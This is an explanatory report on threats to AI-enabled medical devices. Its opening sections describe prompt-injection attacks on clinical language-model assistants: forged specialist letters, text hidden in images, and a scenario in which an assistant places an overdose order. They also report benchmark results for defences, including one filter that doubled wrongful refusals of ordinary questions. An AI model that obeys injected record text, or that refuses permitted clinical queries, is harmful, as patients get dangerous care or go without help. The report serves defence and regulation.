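Hidden instructions are harder to spot in medical records because the records are full of instructions and opinions that the model is supposed to use. If a cardiologist writes that a patient should stop a drug before surgery, a good summary includes that. A false note in the same style doesn't look like an attack. Even without giving an order, a note that attributes the wrong treatment to a panel of specialists can mislead the model.

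Many clinical assistants also search for relevant documents, such as treatment guidelines, and add them to the model's input before it answers. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who alters one guideline could affect every patient for whom the assistant retrieves it.

Images can carry instructions too, because vision-language models read words that appear in a picture. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) put hard-to-notice text in medical images. They ran 594 attacks on Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core and GPT-4o, and all four models were vulnerable. The attack needed no access to the models' parameters. Newer models have since replaced the four tested.

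### When the model can place orders

Hidden instructions can cause a model to mislead a doctor even if it only writes summaries. If the model can also call tools, which are programs that carry out actions for it, an attacker can use it to do things the attacker has no permission to do.

Suppose an assistant on a hospital ward can read the records of every patient there and place drug orders through the hospital's ordering system. An outside clinic has an account that can add letters to a patient's record but cannot read the rest of it or order anything. An attacker steals the clinic's password.

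The attacker files a letter about a patient who takes a blood thinner, including text that presents a higher dose as already agreed. The next day, a doctor asks the assistant to update the patient's medication list. The assistant reads the letter and sends an order for the higher dose. The ordering system confirms that the assistant's account may order drugs for this patient and accepts the order.

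The attacker never gained the right to prescribe and didn't need the administrator or root privileges involved in taking over the computer. Security engineers call a program misused this way a "confused deputy". The hospital's logs would show a valid order from a valid account, so an investigator would have to find out what the assistant had read beforehand.

Giving the assistant only the permissions of the doctor using it would stop the letter from affecting other doctors' patients, but it would not protect this patient, because the doctor is allowed to order the higher dose. Letting the assistant draft orders but not submit them would help more, because the wrong dose would remain a draft unless someone approved it.

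### How often injected text leads to serious harm

Researchers usually measure prompt injection by how often the model follows the injected instructions. This rate is a poor guide to the danger for patients because copying a false citation into an otherwise sound answer counts the same as recommending a fatal dose.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark released in February, grades the clinical harm in each answer from 0 to 4. It reports the share of answers that score at least 2 as attack success and the share that score at least 3 as severe harm. Because both figures come from the same harm scale, they separate moderate from severe harm but don't directly measure whether the model obeyed the hidden instructions.

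The benchmark has 9,697 cases, of which 1,226 contain an attack. The others test how models handle ordinary and borderline questions. In 644 of the attacks the injected text is in the user's question (direct injection), and in 582 it is in a retrieved document (indirect injection). The tests covered 13 open models, six of which had extra training on medical text. The table shows results for four of the 13 models without any defence.

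| Model | Direct, at least moderate harm | Direct, severe | Indirect, at least moderate harm | Indirect, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| MMed-Llama 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Qwen and Llama look equally vulnerable to indirect injection on the moderate measure, but Llama gave severely harmful answers more than 20 times as often as Qwen. A hospital that compared the models only on attack success would miss this difference.

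Medical training did not protect the models. The four with the most severe harm from indirect injection were all medically trained, but some of them are also small or old, so the training may not be the cause.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast between models. The number of judgements Lee and colleagues report implies only 131 attacks per model under each defence. Another language model graded the answers, and more than a quarter of its judgements were unreadable. The researchers counted these as unsafe, which probably inflates the rates. Two clinicians who graded a sample of 300 answers agreed well with each other, but this did not directly check the automated grader.

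Every indirect test starts with the poisoned document already in the model's input, so the results don't show how likely an attacker is to get a document into a hospital's library or how often the search would find it. Direct injection needs someone to type or paste the malicious text into the question, which is a more plausible threat for an app that patients use than for a tool that only doctors use.

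### Whether several models are safer than one

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case and agree on an answer. If one copy followed the injected instructions, the others might outvote it.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this in October with two such systems. MDAgents assigns a case to one model or a team, depending on how complex the case is, while MedAgents has specialists discuss every case until they agree. The researchers took 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added to each one passage that argued for a particular wrong answer. They repeated the test with eight styles of attack, two of which used instructions and six persuasion.

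In the table below, attack success is the share of correctly answered questions whose answers the attack switched to the attacker's choice. The best existing defence was PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected text.

| System | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PromptArmor | Attack success, new defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3.8 model | 90.9% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
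| MDAgents with Qwen3.8 | 89.3% | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen3.8 | 90.4% | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| One Llama 3.3 model | 83.2% | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama 3.3 | 81.4% | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Using a team of models helped a little with Qwen but made results worse with Llama. Every model read the same record, so the injected text reached them all. In MDAgents with Llama, a majority of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. A human team working from the same forged letter might have a similar problem.

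### Filtering the text or marking it as untrusted

PromptArmor roughly halved the success rate with Qwen and did even better with Llama, which almost always followed attacks that gave plain instructions. Persuasive text was much harder to filter. PromptArmor flagged none of the injected passages from MPIB or from MedMisBench, another benchmark of misleading medical context.

Two other filters in the study, PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel, reject the whole record if they detect an attack. This leaves the doctor with no answer, so an attacker could trigger the filter to make the assistant useless for a particular patient.

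Putting markers around the record to show that it was untrusted did even less. Attack success stayed about the same, at 27.8% for MDAgents with Qwen and 62.0% with Llama. Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist injected instructions, reduced MDAgents' rate only from 60.9% to 54.7%. It also cut accuracy when there was no attack from 81.4% to 61.9%.

Lee and colleagues tested four simple defences on their own benchmark: stricter standing instructions, a filter on the user's question, a filter on retrieved documents, and both filters together. None brought the rate of severe harm from direct injection below 50.7% for any model. For Meditron 70B, a medical model, the combined filters reduced the rate of severe harm from indirect injection from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised the share of ordinary questions it wrongly refused from 16.0% to 33.6%. The researchers describe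 these defences as diagnostic tools that are not ready for clinical use.

Neither study tested these filters and markers against an attacker who adapts, so their real protection may be weaker than the figures suggest.

### Checking opinions against the patient's findings

In the October study, Sakib and colleagues found that when a model had followed an injected passage, the same model rejected that passage in 84% to 89% of cases if they asked it separately whether the patient's findings supported it. Their new defence builds on this finding instead of looking for injected text.

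One defence checks the medical record after the system has answered. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or a judgement, such as a diagnosis or recommendation. A larger model then checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If one does, the larger model compares every judgement with the findings alone and removes those that the findings and medical knowledge don't support. The system then answers again. When there was no attack, the defence reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records.

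This is the only defence in these studies that was tested against attackers who adapt. On 100 exam questions with Qwen, attackers who knew how the defence worked succeeded in 3% to 14% of cases. Attackers who saw each answer and rewrote their text up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The defence still helps, but attackers who get several tries succeed far more often than the 4% to 7% in the main test. A member of staff or a patient who uses the app could see every answer and revise their text in this way, but an outsider who files a letter may never see one.

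The defence also removes some correct opinions. Adding an accurate specialist note to each case raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the defence on. On a harder set of questions, the note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the defence reduced it to 52%. A specialist's opinion is most useful when the model doesn't know the answer, which is also when the model can't confirm that opinion.

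The method does not verify the findings themselves, so if an attacker changes a potassium result instead of adding an opinion, the check will compare the doctor's judgements with a false number. Countering this requires defences against false data injection, such as authenticated readings.

### Limiting what the model can do

A hospital can also limit what injected text can do, on the assumption that some will get through. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested this approach in an application that writes hospital reports, including some on whether a patient has Covid-19. The patients were fictional, but the chest X-rays came from a public dataset.

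In the original design, one model had access to every tool. The redesign divided the work among four models, each limited to a fixed list of tools. It also assembled the models' input on the server, where users could not edit it, and added a filter. Kearns compared the designs using five small commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano).

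| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports without an attack | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Success of attacks through retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Success of attacks through free-text fields | 42% | 25% |
| Success of attacks that aimed to misuse a tool | 28% | 0% |
| Success of attacks that changed the diagnosis through a free-text field | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The attacks in the last two rows are also counted in the rows above them. The original design allowed tool misuse in seven of 25 trials. In six of those seven, the model in the redesigned system still tried to call the tool, and the permission list blocked it. So the protection didn't depend on the model recognising the attack, which is a big advantage over filters and training. The redesign also stopped all disclosure of patient records, which had occurred seven times with the original design.

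The redesign barely affected attacks that changed the diagnosis through a free-text field. The model already has permission to write a diagnosis, so the attacker needs no extra permission. Of the 35 attacks that still worked against the redesign, 32 altered the Covid-19 result or its probability. Two attacks that imitated a physician's note succeeded against every model in both designs. The filter rejected only two of the 20 free-text attacks, both crude.

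Kearns suggests sending the X-ray program's result straight to the report, so that the language model cannot change it. Software could then flag any sentence in the report that contradicts the result. This seems promising for values that another program calculates, but Kearns has not tested it, and it would not protect a judgement that only the language model makes.

The study is limited because Kearns scored the results alone, ran each attack once per model and design, and did not test attackers who adapt. Larger models might do better. Still, a permission list should resist clever wording better than a filter, because rephrasing the text doesn't add a tool to the list. An attacker could misuse the tools that are on it.

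The usual safeguard for those permitted tools is confirmation by a clinician, which none of the three studies tested. In the ward example, confirmation would prevent the overdose only if the doctor noticed the wrong dose. The approval screen should therefore take the drug and dose directly from the ordering system and show which document prompted the change. If it shows only the assistant's summary, the doctor may be approving text that the attacker has influenced. Asking for approval of every minor step is also risky, because people tend to click through requests they see all day.

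### How far this applies to authorised devices

Few authorised devices, possibly only one, are exposed to prompt injection today. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive, some time after August 2026, that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI, which matches Mesko's finding. But the company UpDoc says its insulin app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses large language models to talk to patients.

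The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't mention a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service" that patients can use by voice or text, and a separate clinical service. A healthcare provider sets the starting dose, maximum dose, glucose targets and adjustment rule, which the software uses to calculate the patient's insulin dose. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the same split, with a language model for the conversation and a locked algorithm for the dose. The FDA may not count a model in that role as a generative AI device, which would explain the conflicting statements.

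This design illustrates narrow permissions. If it works as described, injected text cannot make the model invent a dose or exceed the provider's maximum. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the main remaining danger is the model passing on wrong facts. If it recorded a glucose level incorrectly, the locked algorithm would calculate correctly from the wrong number. The FDA summary says UpDoc supplied cybersecurity documentation but doesn't describe any test for prompt injection.

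Many other generative tools in medicine are not regulated as devices. For example, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added generative wellness advice in 2024 and said that it didn't need FDA review. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most companies are staying with functions such as administrative work while they wait for clearer rules. An AI assistant in a hospital could therefore read notes and call tools even though no regulator has tested it against injected text.

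The FDA has begun to consider what such testing might involve. In August 2026 it released a discussion paper, which it describes on its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, as neither guidance nor a proposed policy. The paper suggests rating a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An assistant that placed drug orders by itself would score high on both.

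According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's paper proposes ten areas for testing. In one, which covers prompt injection, refusing too many legitimate requests also counts as a failure. That test would have exposed the problem with Meditron's filters. Another checks whether a device that uses tools stops for human approval before taking an irreversible action. The FDA's paper proposes testing the finished device as well as the language model inside it. That makes sense for prompt injection, because Kearns got very different results from the same five models in two designs.

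Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative functions count as devices, or how much testing each level of risk would require. The FDA's paper also proposes no separate framework for systems that plan and act by themselves. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that it doesn't discuss how manufacturers should set the design requirements behind their pass marks. For prompt injection, someone would have to decide whether a 4% attack success rate is acceptable, and against what kind of attacker.

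The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, partly because it would reduce the cost of getting a device to market. Lenz doubts the FDA would do this, since it has been reluctant to make similar trades before. If the manufacturer repeats its injection tests, monitoring could reveal that an update to the underlying model has made a device easier to mislead. Reviewing a sample of ordinary outputs is much less likely to catch an attack on one patient.

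Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments. The comment period closed on 19 October.

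## How a compromised device harms patients

A compromised device can hurt a patient in four ways. It can deliver the wrong treatment itself, lead a clinician to the wrong diagnosis, fail to raise an alarm (or raise a false one), or stop working when someone needs it. These failures differ in how quickly they cause harm and how much of that harm doctors can undo.

### Four routes to harm

A compromised device harms patients fastest when it delivers treatment without anyone's approval. For example, a falsely high glucose reading can cause an automated insulin pump to deliver a fatal overdose within hours. Sugar or the hormone glucagon will raise the patient's glucose if somebody notices in time, but prolonged, very low glucose can permanently injure the brain. Withholding insulin usually takes longer to cause serious harm, which leaves more time to correct the error.

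A wrong diagnosis harms a patient when a clinician acts on it or decides not to act because of it. How soon the harm follows depends on the disease. A missed brain bleed can kill within hours, while a missed breast cancer may grow for months before anyone finds it, when treatment is still possible but may be less likely to work. Mitra and colleagues list vision loss as the possible result of an error by IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, and a potentially fatal surgical mistake for NuVasive Pulse, which monitors a patient's nerves during operations. A surgeon may act on the output of NuVasive Pulse almost at once. A second test can correct a false cancer diagnosis in time to prevent an unnecessary operation, but it can't reverse one that has already been done.

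A missing alarm is most dangerous when the patient has only minutes, as in a cardiac arrest. Undetected atrial fibrillation may do no harm for months and then cause a stroke. Late treatment still protects the patient from then on, but it doesn't reverse a stroke that has already happened. False alarms harm patients more indirectly, because they lead to unnecessary treatment and staff learn to ignore the device.

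Losing a device can delay a patient's treatment even when staff have a fallback. In March 2026 a cyberattack hit Stryker, a large maker of hospital equipment. It reportedly affected systems including Lifenet, which sends heart traces from ambulances to hospitals (RTTNews, *Cyberattack Disrupts Systems at Medical Device Maker Stryker*, 2026). A crew can describe a trace over the radio, but the hospital then has less information as it prepares to treat a heart attack.

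### What the recall and injury reports contain

Faults have already caused trouble by all four routes. Mitra and colleagues searched two FDA databases for problems with the devices on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices, which had 1,016 entries in December 2024. One database holds recalls since November 2002, and the other, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), holds adverse event reports. Much of the information is free text, so they used language-processing software to extract and match the records.

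The paper found more than 1,460 adverse events from 2015 to 2024. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8%, or roughly 114, involved injuries. The most common problem was a poor-quality image, with 421 reports, followed by 103 false negatives and 73 high readings. Another 295 reports had no problem category. Poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, together with false negatives, made up about 60.7% of the reported problems. In an earlier study that the paper cites, over 80% of events involved data acquisition.

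The relatively high numbers of reports for clinical chemistry, cardiology and neurology don't show that a glucose app is riskier than a scan reader, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each product.

Individual reports give a better idea of what goes wrong:

| Device | What happened | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dario glucose monitor | App could log one reading twice; recall of 126,271 units | Wrong treatment |
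| HeartFlow, which assesses coronary arteries from CT scans | Possible false negatives because of image quality and uncertain anatomy | Wrong diagnosis |
| Zio AT heart monitor | Missed an abnormal rhythm because of a Bluetooth problem | Missing alarm |
| LINQ II heart monitor | AI algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation as false | Missing alarm |
| Clarius ultrasound scanner | Connection problem during an emergency-room examination | Loss of the device |

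Mitra and colleagues do not attribute any of the 1,460 events to an attack. They also describe two recalls over security flaws, found in a wider search of diabetes equipment that was not limited to AI. One concerned remote controllers for insulin pumps and affected over 90,000 users. The FDA put it in Class 1, its most serious category. The other covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings an unauthorised person nearby might have been able to change wirelessly. Both recalls concerned possible attacks, and the paper reports no case of a patient being attacked this way.

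The total of 1,460 also includes problems that have little to do with AI, so it is not a count of model errors. The paper gives six examples of recalls "due to software issues", but the stated cause was weak reagent packs for one and bacterial contamination for another.

### Why the reports would probably miss tampering

Attacks may have occurred even though none appear among the 1,460 reports. Manufacturers, hospitals and distributors must report certain events to MAUDE, while clinicians and patients may choose to. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), each report lists the event type as malfunction, injury, death or other, with no category for sabotage. A deliberate attack would therefore look like a malfunction unless someone suspected it and said so in the description.

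An attack is identified only if someone notices the harm, connects it with the device, files a report and then finds evidence of tampering. If each of these happened half the time, only one attack in 16 would be identified. The real rates are unknown, and they may be lower when the attacker is careful. A patient who collapses with low glucose might blame a skipped meal. If the attacker altered the readings on their way to the phone, the manufacturer could test the returned sensor and correctly find nothing wrong with it.

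Ordinary faults often go unreported too. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* (2026), a study of heart-treatment devices, describes substantial under-reporting in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device adverse events. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) questions whether MAUDE captures the kinds of problem that AI-enabled devices tend to have.

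Relevant reports are also hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) searched several regulators' databases and found that the device naming systems had no codes for AI. The researchers had to screen reports by hand because language-processing software proved too inaccurate. Mitra and colleagues relied on similar software, so their count may be too high or too low.

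### Deaths when hospitals lose their systems

The best evidence that cyberattacks harm patients comes from ransomware, which makes services unavailable but usually doesn't alter devices' results. In the working paper *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

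It wasn't obvious in advance that patients would die. Other research has found that hospitals often overtreat people, so a week of less treatment might have been harmless. Sick patients might also go elsewhere during an attack, which would make the hospital's death rate misleadingly low.

To deal with this, the researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack with patients discharged in the previous five weeks. People who are still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers also made the same comparison at hospitals that were not under attack. One control group came from hospitals elsewhere in the same state, and the other from hospitals that ransomware hit later.

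| Patients | Control group | Extra deaths in hospital, percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already admitted | Same state | 0.77 | 20.7% |
| Already admitted | Attacked later | 1.2 | 36.0% |
| Already admitted, severe attacks only | Range across both | 1.28–1.87 | 35.9–55.3% |
| Black patients already admitted | Range across both | 2.20–2.27 | 61.8–73.0% |
| Admitted in the first week of the attack | Range across both | 0.43–0.54 | 12.6–14.5% |

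An increase of 0.77 percentage points means about one more death for every 130 patients. That estimate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). The effect was larger in severe attacks, where hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed care, which makes a causal link more believable. The last row is harder to interpret because hospitals may change which patients they admit during an attack.

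The published version, by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), estimates the increase at 34% to 38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The paper's appendix compares patient volume at attacked hospitals with volume at hospitals attacked later. If the mortality analysis also uses later-attacked hospitals as controls, that would explain why its result is close to the higher of the two working-paper estimates.

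In the working paper, however, deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise. Some patients who died in hospital may otherwise have died soon after leaving, in which case the attacks changed the place or timing of some deaths more than the total. The 30-day figure also includes more deaths from other causes, which makes a small increase harder to detect. The study is good evidence that ransomware endangers inpatients, but it doesn't show how many lives ransomware shortens by more than a few weeks.

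The evidence of disruption is much clearer. Patient volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. The working paper found that outpatient imaging revenue dropped by 44.1% and ambulance arrivals by 26.2%. Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and their own patients showed no sign of higher mortality.

An investigation of one patient's care can sometimes establish that the patient died because of an attack, which statistics like these can't do. On 3 June 2024 ransomware disabled computers at Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust later found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack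 on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death.

The attack also harmed other patients. The BBC cites a *Health Service Journal* report of nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, of which 170 affected patient care. One of those 170 involved severe harm and 14 involved moderate harm, with the rest graded low. The patient who died was waiting for a test result, rather than given a false one. Nobody has reported that the attackers altered any results.

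### Has anyone been harmed by an attack on an AI-enabled device?

A search of recent news on 6 December 2026 found no confirmed case of a deliberate attack on an AI-enabled device harming a patient. The search was not exhaustive, and a case could have gone unrecognised because of the weaknesses in reporting.

In September, the Thai news site posttoday (2026) reported that attackers had reached at least ten medical device companies in 2026. Most of the damage it describes was to business systems and personal data. At iRhythm, which develops heart-rhythm monitoring technology, the intruder demanded money not to publish information that allegedly included patients' health records. Intuitive Surgical said its da Vinci surgical robots kept working normally because they ran on a separate network from the one the intruder had entered.

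The attack on Stryker did affect treatment, again through loss of supply and not manipulation of a device. It stopped ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, according to MedTech Dive, and delayed procedures for some patients who needed custom-made products. Stryker said its devices remained safe to use, and its *Customer Updates* (2026) reported no evidence that the attacker had entered customers' systems.

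An attack on refrigeration equipment is a closer parallel to manipulating a medical device. *It's not just supermarkets* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers raised the temperature and defrosting thresholds in French cold rooms that held blood plasma. No AI was involved, but the method resembles changing a diagnostic threshold on a heart monitor, because the attackers left the equipment running with the wrong settings. Alarms caught the changes before they did any damage. If the attackers had also been able to silence the alarms, staff might have found out much later.

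### Severity, likelihood and an opponent who chooses

Safety engineers judge a hazard by combining the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Suppose hospitals use a pump to give a million doses a year. A fault that kills the patient once in every 10 million doses would cause about one death every ten years, while a fault that causes a mild rash once in every 100 doses would cause about 10,000 rashes a year. Engineers usually place such hazards on a grid of severity against likelihood and decide which combinations are unacceptable.

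This works reasonably well for random faults because tests and past use give some idea of how often they happen. Engineers can also reduce the risk with backups. If each of two independent sensors fails on one day in 1,000, both should fail on only one day in a million. Multiplying the failure rates gives a meaningless answer for an attack, because an attacker who finds a flaw in software that both sensors share can disable them on the same day, and can pick a day when the patient most needs them.

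Past experience is also a poor guide to how attackers will behave. A flaw may go unexploited for ten years because nobody knows about it, and the risk can rise within hours of someone publishing a working way to exploit it. The risk also varies widely between patients. Most people with an insulin pump have no enemy who would tamper with it, so the average risk across all users understates the risk to the few who do.

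Security engineers therefore often replace likelihood with exploitability, meaning how easy a flaw is to use in an attack. Exploitability is easier to assess because it depends more on the product than on the attacker's intentions. But it isn't the probability of an attack, since some easy flaws are never used and a determined attacker may use a difficult one.

### When the software score gets the order wrong

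In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the base score of a flaw whose effects stay within one component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × reach × complexity × privileges × user action

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the loss is high and 0 if there is none. The factors in the second line are larger when an attack is easier.

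A hypothetical insulin pump flaw that lets somebody within radio range send a false dose command could kill the wearer, yet it would receive a medium CVSS score. The attack is technically difficult but needs no login and no action by the patient, so its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62. The attack affects only integrity, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total rounds up to 5.3.

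A research server that anyone on the internet can easily take over without logging in scores 9.8, because all three losses are high, which makes the impact 5.87, and the exploitability is 3.89. The MONAI Label flaw that attackers used against a university server in September has the same score. If the server holds only practice scans and plays no part in treatment, taking it over endangers no patient directly, but a team that worked strictly in order of score would still repair it before the pump.

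Users can adjust the score to reflect their own circumstances, but this only partly solves the problem. Marking integrity as especially important for the pump raises its score to 7.1, still well below the server's unadjusted score.

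## Whether clinicians notice a compromised device

Many AI-enabled devices leave the final decision to a clinician, partly so that someone can catch the device's mistakes. The clinician could also stop an attack, but only if they see the output before it causes harm, have evidence the attacker hasn't tampered with, recognise the error and can override the device.

| | Radiologist reading a scan | Anaesthetist watching a monitor | Patient at home with an insulin app |
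|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Usually minutes to days | Often only minutes | Until they take the dose; none if a pump delivers it automatically |
| Independent evidence | Earlier scans, medical notes, another test | Pulse, skin colour, blood pressure taken by hand | Symptoms, a finger-prick test |
| Why they might miss the error | A good forgery looks like ordinary disease | Many causes could explain the same reading | No clinical training, and may be asleep |
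| How to override | Reject the result or order a new scan | Change the treatment or replace the monitor | Skip the dose or disconnect the pump |

The radiologist has the most time to check for errors, but if the attacker has altered the stored scan, they may have the least independent evidence to compare it with. An anaesthetist can check a blood pressure reading by hand, but will do so only if they suspect it is wrong, and an unconscious patient can't say they feel fine. A patient at home can do a finger-prick test, but might not think to do one until they feel unwell, and low glucose can cause confusion.

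Experts can miss errors for other reasons too. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that measurements vary widely even among patients with the same condition. Staff also use some devices only in rare procedures or emergencies, when they may have no earlier measurements from the same patient to compare with.

### When the device is wrong but the evidence is sound

If an attacker changes the model's answer but not the scan, the radiologist can use the scan to correct the mistake, but may accept it anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. An attacker who silences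 an alarm relies on clinicians making an error of omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

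| Experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm, because the baseline is correct advice rather than unaided reading.

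Wrong advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study. It lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct advice raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. Participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, which may have made them less willing to change their own, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

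*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that an AI's explanations of its answers don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An attacker who controls the device could also alter the explanations. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check, and that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often.

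The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated intensive care ward, 38 physicians set drug and fluid doses for mock patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician treated six patients, choosing doses for each before seeing an AI recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous.

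The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior or second opinion. Junior physicians stopped slightly fewer than senior ones (79% against 83%, a difference that could be due to chance), but they asked for help much more often. A researcher playing a nurse then tried to change physicians' minds and succeeded only 5% of the time.

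These results probably show oversight near its best. The dangerous doses were extreme, whereas a careful attacker would choose a wrong dose that was less obvious. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that the AI hadn't been tested in a prospective trial. They also had accurate information about the patient from the chart, the monitor and the mannequin. Some of their success may have come from a general distrust of the AI, since they also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

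### When the evidence is false too

A second reader adds little if both readers rely on the same forged data, just as the same injected text could mislead a whole team of language models. Suppose a patient's symptoms suggest a 20% chance of cancer, and genuine scans reveal 95% of tumours and never show a false one. A clear scan then lowers the chance of cancer to about 1%. But if an attacker has arranged to erase any tumour from the scan, it will be clear whether or not the patient has cancer, so the chance remains 20% however skilled the radiologist is.

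A clinician whose only evidence comes from the compromised device can detect a forgery only if it leaves visible traces. Otherwise, they need independent evidence, such as a repeat scan on a machine the attacker hasn't touched.

In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues tested whether radiologists could see signs of tampering in 3D lung scans. They trained neural networks to repaint small parts of the scans, adding or removing the lumps that suggest cancer. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed 99.2% of the added cancers as real and missed 95.8% of the removed ones. Only one radiologist reported anything odd: some noise where the software had removed a lump. The radiologists thought a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

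The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added cancers and 90% for removed ones. The warning may not have helped with removed cancers at all, because the paper's patient-by-patient results show an average success rate across the radiologists of about 90% before the warning too. The radiologists also reported tampering in some genuine scans and had little confidence in their answers.

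Cruder forgeries were easier to spot. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, a radiologist who was looking for tampering identified all ten but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Image generation has improved greatly since 2019, and anyone can now use it without training a network. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which Tordjman and colleagues showed 17 radiologists 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. The radiologists first rated the quality of a set that included fakes from ChatGPT, and only 41% mentioned AI-generated images when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Once they knew about the fakes, they distinguished real X-rays from fake ones with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Radiologists with more years of experience were no more accurate.

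JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that the radiologists interpreted the medical findings with about 92% accuracy on both fake and real images. Their diagnostic skill therefore does not protect against a convincing forgery. It may help the attacker, because a skilled radiologist will reliably find the disease the attacker added.

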